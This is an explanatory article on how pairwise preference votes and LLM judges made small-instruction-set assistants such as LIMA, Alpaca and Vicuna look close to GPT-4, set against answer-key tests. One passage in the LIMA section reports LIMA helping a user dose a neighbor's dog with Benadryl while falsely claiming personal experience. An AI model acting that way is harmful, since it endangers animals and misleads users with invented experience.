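# How pairwise preference evaluations favored assistants tuned on small instruction sets

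## Instruction tuning and how two answers are compared

Developers build a chat assistant in two stages. They first train a large language model on a huge amount of text, only to predict the next word from the words so far. This produces a base model. They then train it on far less material so that it answers people instead of continuing their text. In 2023 several research groups reported that the second stage could take very little data or money. A thousand well-chosen examples, or a few hundred dollars' worth of machine-written ones, seemed to bring Meta's LLaMA base models close to the leading commercial chatbots.

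Most of the evidence for assistants tuned on small instruction sets came from pairwise comparisons, in which a person or another language model picks the better of two answers to the same request. On tests with known correct answers, these assistants often trailed by much more. Explaining that difference requires knowing what instruction tuning teaches and how individual choices are combined into a percentage.

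### From base model to assistant

A base model continues whatever text it receives as if it were the beginning of a document. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue it with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since such questions often come in lists. After tuning, the model replies that the capital is Paris. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Someone who asked the base model GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, a tuned version of GPT-3, replied in a sentence that people went to the Moon and sent back pictures. GPT-3 presumably had the facts about the Moon landing but continued the prompt instead of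 answering it.

Instruction tuning teaches a model to answer requests by training it on examples, each a request paired with a good answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned a LLaMA model on 1,000 such examples in *LIMA*. One request comes from a researcher who is about to attend a first academic conference and is afraid of being alone there. The answer acknowledges that conferences can be bewildering, gives a bulleted list of tips, such as writing ahead to people whose work you admire and asking your adviser for introductions, and ends with encouragement. Software adds markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Training then uses the same next-word objective as before, but usually only on the words of the answer, so the model practices writing replies rather than requests.

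Such an example contains a few facts about conferences, but the facts change from one example to the next while the style stays much the same. Zhou and colleagues did this deliberately, choosing varied requests and looking for answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

Commercial developers usually went further. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had people write example answers and rank the model's outputs, and it trained GPT-3 to produce outputs like those they ranked highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reported that the company's labelers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. It suggested that the process "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

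Academic groups then looked for cheaper ways to tune models. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples for under $500, and tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them for under $100.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the "unlocking" idea, which they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their word for the second stage) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write like a forum troll, an encyclopedia or a patient tutor, and tuning trains it to write like the tutor.

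A modest number of consistent examples might be enough if tuning only has to point out a style the model can already produce, provided the requests are varied enough to show that the style applies everywhere. If tuning had to supply knowledge, the number of examples would have to grow with the amount there is to know.

If tuning adds almost no knowledge, a tuned LLaMA has roughly the same knowledge as the base model. If it then does well in side-by-side comparisons against a much stronger model, either the base model was already close to the stronger model in knowledge, or the judges were choosing largely on other grounds. The comparison alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

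The hypothesis is also vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that nobody had pinned down "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats", which let supporters and critics argue past one another. Their replacement measures the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of at least $\delta$ on a task $T$ when the program can use the model's weights $\theta$:

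$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

A tuning script counts as such a program, and its length includes the training examples. The hypothesis is then that many tasks which would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one given a pretrained model. On some tasks, programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. But getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Full post-training, meaning everything developers do after pretraining, cut that length by several orders of magnitude. So whether tuning looks superficial depends a good deal on how high one sets $\delta$.

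Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the hypothesis wrong. He grants that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of evaluations, mostly preference-based ones. He argues that those gains do not always carry over to harder skills, and that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across many reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format.

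### One comparison, step by step

A researcher gives two models the same request, such as one for advice or a travel itinerary, and collects one answer from each. A judge sees the request and the answers, labeled A and B, without the models' names. The researcher repeats this for a few hundred requests and counts the judgments. Zhou and colleagues asked their judges to imagine that they had written the request themselves and to say which answer best satisfied it. Judges could choose A as significantly better, B as significantly better, or neither.

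In the basic version of pairwise comparison, the judge has no correct answer to consult, so noticing a mistake takes knowledge or effort, while tone and layout are visible at a glance.

Researchers shuffle the order of the answers because position affects the choice, strongly so when the judge is a language model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders. It gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and in 30% of cases it favored whichever answer came first. Random ordering mostly averages out this bias over many requests. A more cautious method is to ask twice, swapping the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues recorded all other results as ties, so some of their ties are pairs where the two verdicts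 conflicted, not pairs that GPT-4 judged equally good.

### What a tie is worth

In an invented example with 100 requests, model X wins 20 comparisons, ties 25 and loses 55. There are three common ways to report this result.

| Measure | Calculation | Model X | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict win rate | wins ÷ all | 20% | 55% |
| Better-or-equal rate | (wins + ties) ÷ all | 45% | 80% |
| Win rate with half credit for ties | (wins + ½ ties) ÷ all | 32.5% | 67.5% |

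All three figures are correct, but "45%" sounds like a closer contest than "20%". Only the half-credit figures for the two models add up to 100%. The better-or-equal rate rises when judges become less decisive, and a judge who called every comparison a tie would give both models 100%. LIMA's best-known figure, 43% against GPT-4, is a better-or-equal rate.

*ORAV* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate video with sound, still gives half credit for ties when computing win rates, and it counts order conflicts as ties. Dropping ties instead would give model X 20 wins out of 75, or about 27%. Some statistical models treat a tie as information in its own right. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) covers one in which a tie occurs when the gap between two chatbots' underlying scores is too small for the judge to notice.

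Some published counts are incomplete. Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca blind with text-davinci-003, with the five student authors as judges, and reported that Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. They drew the requests from an existing test set of 252, which leaves 73 unaccounted for. They do not say whether those were ties. If so, Alpaca's strict win rate was 36% and its better-or-equal rate was 65%.

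### Why researchers adopted the method

Most of what people ask a chatbot for, such as a wedding toast, has no single right answer. Older automatic metrics score an answer by its overlap with a reference text, which makes little sense when thousands of different toasts would do. Preference comparisons captured a difference that existing benchmarks mostly missed. Zheng and colleagues noted that users strongly preferred tuned assistants to base models, yet tests such as MMLU, described below, barely distinguished the two.

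Human judges, however, are slow and expensive. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an evaluation tool from 2023, 1,000 human judgments cost $300 and took about ten hours of work. GPT-4 did the same job for $13.60 in under half an hour. The substitution gained acceptance because several studies found that a model's choices matched people's choices about as often as people's choices matched each other. The next table includes one of these studies, from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023).

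| Study | Judge and people agree | People agree | How the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 78% | 82% | Half a point if only one side called a tie |
| Zheng and colleagues | 85% | 81% | Tied votes left out |
| Zheng and colleagues | 66% | 63% | Ties kept as a third outcome |
| Dubois and colleagues | 65% | 66% | Against the majority of three people |
| *AlpacaEval* | 69% | 66% | Against the majority of three people |

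The rows are not comparable because a judge choosing at random would score 50% in Zheng and colleagues' first row and 33% in their second. Within each row, though, the two figures are close.

This is decent evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for a crowd worker, but rather weak evidence that either was judging well. Individual votes are noisy, and in the *AlpacaEval* data one worker disagreed with the majority of three others about a third of the time. GPT-4 is more consistent, which alone can raise its agreement with the majority above a person's, even if its judgment is no better. *AlpacaEval*'s documentation also includes a "judge" that always picks the longer answer, and it agreed with the human majority in 62% of cases. Averaging over hundreds of requests removes random disagreement, but not a preference that most of the judges share.

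### AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval

In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues assembled 805 instructions from five existing collections, chosen so that results would resemble those on real requests to a public demo of Alpaca. They compared each model's answers with those of text-davinci-003. For each instruction, the judge had to choose one of the two answers, and a model's win rate was the percentage of instructions on which the judge chose its answer. For routine use, the judge was a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from different language models and prompts, which the researchers checked against paid crowd workers.

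As judged by crowd workers, the LLaMA base model won 6.5% of its comparisons, a version tuned on 10,000 of Alpaca's examples won 44.3%, and one tuned on all 52,000 won 40.7%. The difference between the two tuned models is small enough to be chance, and the simulated judges ranked them in the opposite order. By this measure, tuning helped a great deal but the additional 42,000 examples made little difference, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. Win rates do not isolate accuracy, so they can't show whether the extra examples improved it.

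AlpacaEval turned this design into a public leaderboard. It kept the 805 instructions, allowed longer reference answers from text-davinci-003, and used GPT-4 as the sole judge. The two answers were shown in random order, and identical answers earned half credit. A later version used GPT-4 Turbo both to write the reference answers and to judge. Instead of choosing one answer, the judge gave a probability that the tested model's answer was better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) then added a statistical correction for answer length.

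Alpaca's results show that a win rate is not a fixed measure of quality. Its five authors judged it level with text-davinci-003. Crowd workers comparing the same two models on the 805 instructions gave Alpaca a win rate of 40.7%, and GPT-4 gave it 26.5% in the first AlpacaEval. In the later version, against GPT-4 Turbo, it scored 2.6%. Its win rate fell because the judges, the reference answers and finally the opponent changed, not because Alpaca became worse.

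### Tests with an answer key

The alternative is to ask questions whose answers are already known. Three such tests recur in this debate:

- MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic, and only the final number counts.
- Natural Questions uses real queries that people typed into Google, with short answers that annotators found in Wikipedia.

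Questions with fixed answers can be scored without judging style. If a model is asked how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, it gets one point for "five" and none for anything else, no matter how pleasant its explanation is. The score measures accuracy, so it doesn't depend on which other models are tested. It is also narrow, because a model can choose the right answer and still be useless in conversation.

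Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with an MMLU question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds in the secondary market. The LLaMA-13B base model and Vicuna-13B, a chatbot tuned from it, both answered correctly that the money supply increases, so an answer key would score them equally. The researchers then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated variations on "increasing the money supply", while Vicuna wrote three tidy paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and jobs. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer and called it relevant and accurate. But Vicuna's first paragraph said the purchases might raise rates on mortgages and credit cards, when bond buying normally lowers them. An economist might well have chosen Vicuna's answer too, given the alternative, but a vote for A or B would not record the mistake.

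## What LIMA's comparisons measured

LIMA made the best-known case for small instruction sets, and nearly all of its evidence consists of pairwise preference votes. Zhou and colleagues tuned the largest LLaMA model, which has 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They reported that people found its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, and they took this and similar results to "strongly suggest" that a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining. But people voted only on which answer they liked better. Whether their votes are evidence about knowledge depends on how the researchers built the training set, chose the test requests and instructed the judges.

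### A thousand examples in one voice

Three quarters of the examples come from community websites. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Source | Examples | Average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 |
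| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 |

The wikiHow articles are a fifth of the examples but more than half of the answer text.

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, went through the most filtering. The researchers looked for high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and took the top answer to each if it had a score of at least 10. They then dropped answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters (around 200 words) or longer than 4,096 (around 700), were written in the first person, or referred to other answers. They removed links and images but kept lists and blocks of code.

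The score filter checks quality, since a high score on a site where programmers and mathematicians vote is decent evidence that an answer is right. The other filters concern form. They exclude correct answers that are only two sentences long, and any answer that uses the word "I", including those that begin "I think" or "I'm not sure".

The researchers used each wikiHow title as the request and the article as the answer, changing the usual opening "This article" to "The following answer". They picked Reddit stories and poems by hand because the most popular replies there are often jokes. In the 200 answers they wrote themselves, they kept a uniform tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it, as in the conference example. Early experiments suggested that this consistent format improved the model. In thirteen of the examples, they refused all or part of a harmful request and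 explained why.

Very small additions to the training data could change how the model wrote. An early version, trained on 994 examples, did not reliably follow requests for a particular structure. When asked for a coffee-shop marketing plan under five given headings, it wrote a general business summary instead. The researchers added six examples with formatting constraints, none of them a marketing plan, and the new version filled in every heading. In a separate experiment, they added 30 sample conversations, and the share of replies they graded excellent in live chats rose from 45% to 76%. Both results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, since six examples are unlikely to teach a model much about marketing.

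The researchers also chose the final model by how its answers read. They trained it for 15 passes over the data but kept a version from between the fifth and tenth pass, which they selected by hand using 50 additional requests. Perplexity, the usual automatic measure, did not help them choose. It is high when a model predicts unseen text badly. As training went on, LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 unseen Stack Exchange examples rose, while ChatGPT gave its answers better grades.

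### Three hundred requests and five opponents

One group of the researchers had written training requests, and a second group wrote 230 test requests based on their own interests and those of their friends. Another 70 came from the Reddit forum AskReddit. The published samples include requests for a shakshuka recipe, a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin about a California power company, and advice about a bright six-year-old who finds school boring. The research group GAIR posted all 300 test requests on Hugging Face in its *Dataset for LIMA*, along with 1,030 training examples, which matches the original thousand plus the 30 conversations.

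Each model answered each request once, in April 2023. Four of the five models compared with LIMA were commercial: GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and OpenAI's DaVinci003 (text-davinci-003), which had also generated Alpaca's training data. The fifth was a larger version of Alpaca, which the researchers made by tuning LIMA's base model, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, on all 52,000 Alpaca examples.

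The researchers asked crowd workers to imagine that they had a super-intelligent assistant and to choose the answer that "best satisfies your needs". The instructions did not mention accuracy. The researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-4 as the judge, using the same instructions.

| Opponent | Judge | LIMA wins | Tie | LIMA loses | LIMA better or equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |
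| | GPT-4 | 19% | 15% | 66% | 34% |
| Claude | People | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| | GPT-4 | 14% | 23% | 63% | 37% |
| Bard | People | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| | GPT-4 | 27% | 26% | 47% | 53% |
| DaVinci003 | People | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| | GPT-4 | 54% | 23% | 23% | 77% |
| Alpaca 65B | People | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| | GPT-4 | 64% | 19% | 17% | 83% |

LIMA's 43% better-or-equal rate against GPT-4 consists of 18% wins and 25% ties. People preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time, so GPT-4 won more than three comparisons for each one it lost. GPT-4's better-or-equal rate, which also counts ties, is 82%. The ties include mild preferences for GPT-4, since judges could pick a winner only if it was *significantly* better.

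People and GPT-4 ranked LIMA's opponents in the same order by how often they judged LIMA's response better or equal. But GPT-4 rated LIMA lower than people did against the three strongest models and higher against the two weakest.

LIMA's result against Alpaca deserves more weight than the figures for GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 that lead the abstract, if only because Alpaca is the one opponent built on the same base model. LIMA won 53% of the time to Alpaca's 26%, with a fiftieth of the tuning data. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, the two models had almost the same knowledge, so the judges' preference for LIMA must have come from the length, tone and layout of the answers, or from how well each model used what it knew. If the votes mainly reflected knowledge, then tuning had changed how much the models knew, and the result would contradict the hypothesis rather than support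 it.

### How far chance could move the results

With 300 requests, luck matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool and gives the standard error of a yes-or-no score as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. For LIMA's better-or-equal rate against GPT-4, $p = 0.43$ and $n = 300$, which gives 0.029. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 5.6 points, so the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 49%.

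To find out which model was ahead, one can score each request +1 for a LIMA win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and then ask whether the average differs from zero. If $w$ is the share of wins and $l$ the share of losses, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}}$$

Among human judges, LIMA trailed GPT-4 by 39 points and Claude by 30, and led Alpaca by 27. Each gap had a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, so these differences are too large to attribute to chance. But LIMA led DaVinci003 by only 9 points and trailed Bard by 9, both with a margin of error of 10, so the human study alone does not establish that LIMA beat DaVinci003. GPT-4's judgments are stronger evidence that it did, with LIMA ahead by 31 points and a margin of error of 9.

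These margins already include the randomness that comes from collecting only one answer per request from each model. In one of Miller's worked examples, where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, this randomness accounts for two thirds of the variance, and collecting several answers per question would reduce it. The margins describe how the results might vary with another 300 requests of the same kind, but they do not account for how the results might differ if another group of people had written the requests.

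### What the agreement scores can show

The agreement scores given earlier, 82% between two crowd workers and 78% between a crowd worker and GPT-4, come from 50 shared comparisons. A comparison counted for half a point when exactly one of the two judges called a tie. Agreement between two of the researchers was also 78%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with human annotators.

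The half points make these scores look higher than they are. Suppose two judges ignore the answers and choose A, B or tie at random, each with probability one third. They match a third of the time. In another four ninths of cases, exactly one of them calls a tie. Their expected score is

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{4}{9} = \frac{5}{9} \approx 56\%$$

A judge who called every comparison a tie without reading the responses would do slightly better. People in the main study called ties about 23% of the time, so this judge would score around 61% against them.

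The usual correction for chance agreement subtracts the chance score and divides by the largest possible improvement on chance. With 56% as the chance score, 82% becomes about 0.6 and 78% about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both scores show moderate agreement beyond chance. The sample is also small, at 50 comparisons. The difference between 82% and 78% is two points out of 50, and the margin of error on either score could be as much as 11 percentage points. The researchers had also screened the crowd workers and kept those who agreed with one another most, which probably raised the human score.

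Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a similar drop in 21 more recent LLM judges. On comparisons that human experts had also judged, the models' raw agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't explain all of the drop, because with three equally likely labels, correcting 85% for chance would give about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, so much of the remaining disagreement is presumably about when to call a tie.

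Even perfect agreement between judges would not rule out a shared bias. Two judges would agree every time if both always chose the longer answer, or if both always chose the more confident-sounding one.

A judge can be consistent with itself and still be biased. Zhou and colleagues noted that GPT-4 almost always agreed with itself. But Norman and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly from run to run, scoring 0.992 out of 1, even though it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. They showed every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often.

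### Fifty answers graded one at a time

The LIMA team also graded 50 randomly chosen answers individually. They rated 25 excellent and 19 as passes, and found that 6 failed to meet the requirements of the request. A model can win a comparison with a bad answer if the other answer is worse, but these grades don't depend on an opponent. They suggest that LIMA's answers were usually good enough to use.

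The grades are still a loose measure. It is unclear whether "met the requirements of the prompt" included getting the facts right, and the paper does not describe any fact-checking. The people who built the model graded its answers and did not grade any other model this way, so we can't know how many of GPT-4's answers they would have called excellent. With only 50 answers, the 12% failure rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

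Forty-three of the 50 requests resembled a training example in format. To test LIMA on unfamiliar requests, the researchers added 13 to the remaining seven and graded all 20 answers. Nine were excellent, seven passed and four failed. This is close to the overall pattern, though the researchers acknowledged that the sample is small.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also examined 30 sensitive requests from the test set and judged 24 of the model's answers safe. LIMA did worse when the request was openly or implicitly malicious, with 6 safe answers out of 10. One user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbor's barking dog. LIMA replied that it had used Benadryl on dogs before and gave guidance on tablets and doses. This claim of experience is false, but it reads like advice from someone knowledgeable.

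### The ablations and their six-point scale

The claim that quality matters more than quantity comes from ablations, experiments that change one part of training and keep the rest fixed. For these, Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion parameters on different datasets, generated five answers to each test request, and had ChatGPT grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| 2,000 training examples from | Average grade |
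|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | 3.33 |

Filtering the Stack Exchange examples raised the average grade by half a point. The researchers credited the gap in grades between Stack Exchange and wikiHow to variety, because every wikiHow request is a "how to" question, although they noted that the two sources differ in other ways. Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange set from 2,000 examples to 32,000 did not raise the grade.

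The wording of the scale affects what these numbers mean. A 3 was for a relevant, clear and complete answer that might lack detail. A 4 required detail and additional information. A 5 required insight as well, but described an answer whose structure was poorly organized. The 6 was reserved for answers that were easy to follow because they used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. If ChatGPT followed these instructions, a superb answer in plain paragraphs could not get the top grade. None of the six descriptions mentions whether the answer is correct. (Rubrics can do much better than this, as later work on written criteria shows.)

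The averages lie between 3 and 4, so the rule about lists may have mattered less than the demand for detail lower on the scale. The filters had favored detailed answers by removing every answer under 1,200 characters. They had also selected for high votes, so the half-point gain could reflect better content, fuller answers or both. Longer training answers were not enough to earn higher grades, though. The wikiHow answers were more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange ones, but the model trained on them got lower grades than the one trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers.

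The finding on quantity has not held up in general. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) also tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, using web text paired with requests that a model had written to match. Adding more examples that the model rated highly steadily raised the win rate against text-davinci-003, while adding unselected examples did not help. Several of these researchers had worked on LIMA, and they presented the result as a contrast to it. The added answers averaged 1,663 characters, against 1,072 in the starting set, so part of the rising win rate may reflect length. Still, the lack of improvement on ChatGPT's six-point scale is weak evidence that more good data adds nothing.

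### What the design cannot separate

The LIMA paper reports no tests scored for correctness, such as MMLU, math problems or code that is run to see if it works. It also does not compare LIMA with the untuned LLaMA model. To show that knowledge comes from pretraining, one would want to measure what the model knew before and after tuning, and the study measured neither. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper, illustrates the risk of relying on preferences alone. In its comparison on math problems, a judge favored a model tuned on LIMA's data over a rival that solved the problems far more often.

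One of LIMA's published conversations shows how an error can go unnoticed. A user asks for a fictional eyewitness account of the Apollo 11 landing. LIMA's account gives exact times but has Buzz Aldrin step onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although LIMA had correctly mentioned Armstrong's first step earlier in the conversation. The account is fiction, and this conversation was not among the 300 comparisons, but a judge unsure of the history would have had no reason to mark it down.

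The researchers also did not report how long each model's answers were or adjust for differences in length. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, later tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on each dataset. Its answers averaged 212 tokens with LIMA's data and 86 with Alpaca's. If the 65-billion-parameter versions behaved similarly, judges were usually comparing a full answer from LIMA with a much shorter one from Alpaca. They may have been right to prefer the fuller answer, but the result does not show whether they liked its content, length or style.

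LIMA and DaVinci003 also had different base models, so a difference between them could come from pretraining, tuning or both. This makes it harder to interpret LIMA's better results, which Zhou and colleagues found striking because DaVinci003 was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, "a supposedly superior alignment method".

Finally, the test requests were not independent of the training set. The researchers split into two groups to keep the two sets apart, but admitted in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, and that the resulting shared assumptions were visible in the data. LIMA was therefore trained on the kinds of request its makers thought people would make, then tested on requests from colleagues with similar ideas. The commercial models may also have had an advantage, since they could have been trained on millions of real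 users' requests.

### The case for taking the preferences at face value

The votes are still meaningful. When someone asks for advice about a lonely child, that person's preference is probably the best available measure of whether an answer helps. A clear layout and a considerate opening are part of what makes such an answer good.

The judges preferred GPT-4 to LIMA by three to one and Claude to LIMA by more than two to one, so they were not simply won over by LIMA's style, although GPT-4 and Claude may have been better at style too. Both were polished products from leading developers. LIMA was tuned on only 1,000 examples and still won outright against GPT-4 nearly one time in five, which was a notable result in the spring of 2023, whatever the reason for the wins.

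The researchers were fairly modest about LIMA as a product, much more so than in their claim about where a model's knowledge comes from. They wrote that writing training examples like LIMA's takes a great deal of mental effort and is hard to scale up. They also said that LIMA was less robust than commercial assistants, and that an unlucky sample or an adversarial request could often produce a weak answer.

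Some outside evidence supports the result against DaVinci003. Li and colleagues reported that LIMA won 62.7% of its comparisons with that model on AlpacaEval, whose 805 requests came from other collections. The equivalent figure in the original study was 65.5%, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties counted as half a win. So LIMA's lead does not seem to depend on requests that its own team wrote. But AlpacaEval also used GPT-4 as the judge, so any bias toward long or tidy answers would have affected both figures.

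## Experiments with models that imitated ChatGPT

Zhou and colleagues collected votes on LIMA's answers but did not measure what the model knew. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), from a group at UC Berkeley that same spring, reports both kinds of evaluation for open models tuned on text written by ChatGPT. Crowd workers who compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's rated the best models about level with it. On most of the tests with an answer key, however, those models did no better than the base models they came from.

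An imitation model, such as Alpaca, is tuned on the output of a stronger proprietary chatbot. The method is attractive because anyone can collect a chatbot's answers, even if its weights and training data are secret. If tuning on those answers also transferred the chatbot's abilities, no company could stay ahead for long. Seven of the eight researchers had already helped build an imitation model called Koala, and the quality of the new models' answers surprised them at first.

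### Vicuna and the 90% figure

The best-known claim of near parity with ChatGPT came from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), a blog post by researchers at Berkeley and several other universities. They tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT. The training cost around $300, and they said the resulting chatbot had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

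The figure is based on 80 questions that GPT-4 wrote, ten in each of eight categories such as role-play and estimation problems. GPT-4 then scored each answer in a pair out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the researchers added up the scores.

| Vicuna's opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, untuned | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
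| Bard | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

Vicuna's 638 points are 92% of ChatGPT's 693, but this percentage means little because weak answers also earn many points. The untuned LLaMA averaged 6.4 out of 10, which by the same arithmetic would give it 74% of ChatGPT's quality, although base models often fail to follow a request at all. Vicuna's total also depended on the model it was compared with: it scored 704 points against Alpaca and 638 against ChatGPT, apparently for the same answers. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT.

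Vicuna did less well when questions were counted instead of points. GPT-4 rated its answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions and preferred ChatGPT's on the other 55%. LMSYS put an asterisk on the 90% figure and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and code, and that Vicuna might get facts wrong. The 90% figure was repeated more widely than the asterisk, and Gudibande and colleagues cited it among the claims that had convinced many people in the technology industry that open models were rapidly catching up.

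### How the Berkeley study worked

The researchers gathered their training data from the web instead of querying ChatGPT themselves. They took about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a dataset that compares them with human ones, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The requests ranged from market analysis to the history of an invented elven city.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. One series of experiments varied the amount of ChatGPT text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and another varied the size of the base model. Together they compared the benefit of more imitation data with that of a better base model.

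Workers compared each model's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests that did not closely resemble any training example. They did not know which model wrote which answer, and they could rate a pair as equal. They were told to judge overall subjective quality. Three workers, from a total of 71, compared the answers to each request, and the majority decided the result. GPT-4 then judged answers to the same requests.

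The researchers removed coding requests because crowd workers could not reliably check them. That was reasonable, but it also removed a category in which errors are easy to prove by running the code. The ratings therefore cover requests that a layperson could plausibly judge, or at least feel able to judge.

The answer-key tests were MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval, which runs short programs written by the model to check whether they work. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added GSM8K.

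### High ratings and flat test scores

Crowd workers rated about 70% of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The charts do not separate wins from ties. If half the comparisons were ties, for example, ChatGPT would have won 30% and the model 20%. With 255 requests, the margin of error on the 70% figure is about 6 points.

Adding training data hardly raised the ratings people gave, which leveled off early and stayed roughly flat up to 150 million tokens. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern at a lower level, with no model much above 50%. A larger base model did raise the ratings from both people and GPT-4.

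On tests with answer keys, adding broad imitation data left accuracy flat or lowered it, while using a larger base model steadily raised it. Gudibande and colleagues gave exact figures for Natural Questions and for a news-summarization task scored by word overlap with a reference summary. Wang and colleagues, whose wider set of tests the next section covers, disagreed with them about how general the pattern is.

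| Model | Tuned on | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Nothing | 17 | 22.1 |
| | Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 28.7 |
| | Data targeted at the task | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | Nothing | 20 | 27.3 |
| | Broad ChatGPT data | 15 | 30.7 |
| | Data targeted at the task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | | 31 | 39.9 |

After training on a broad set of ChatGPT's outputs, the larger model answered 15% of the Natural Questions correctly, down from 20%, which widened its gap with ChatGPT. Its summaries did improve, but summarizing an article relies on the supplied text rather than the stored knowledge that trivia questions test.

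The score may have dropped from 20 to 15 because of how the model phrased its answers rather than because it forgot anything. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, for instance "Zazu" for the bird in *The Lion King*. The prompt asked for one or two words at most, but the model had just been trained on long, conversational answers. The researchers suspected that this style conflicted with the tests.

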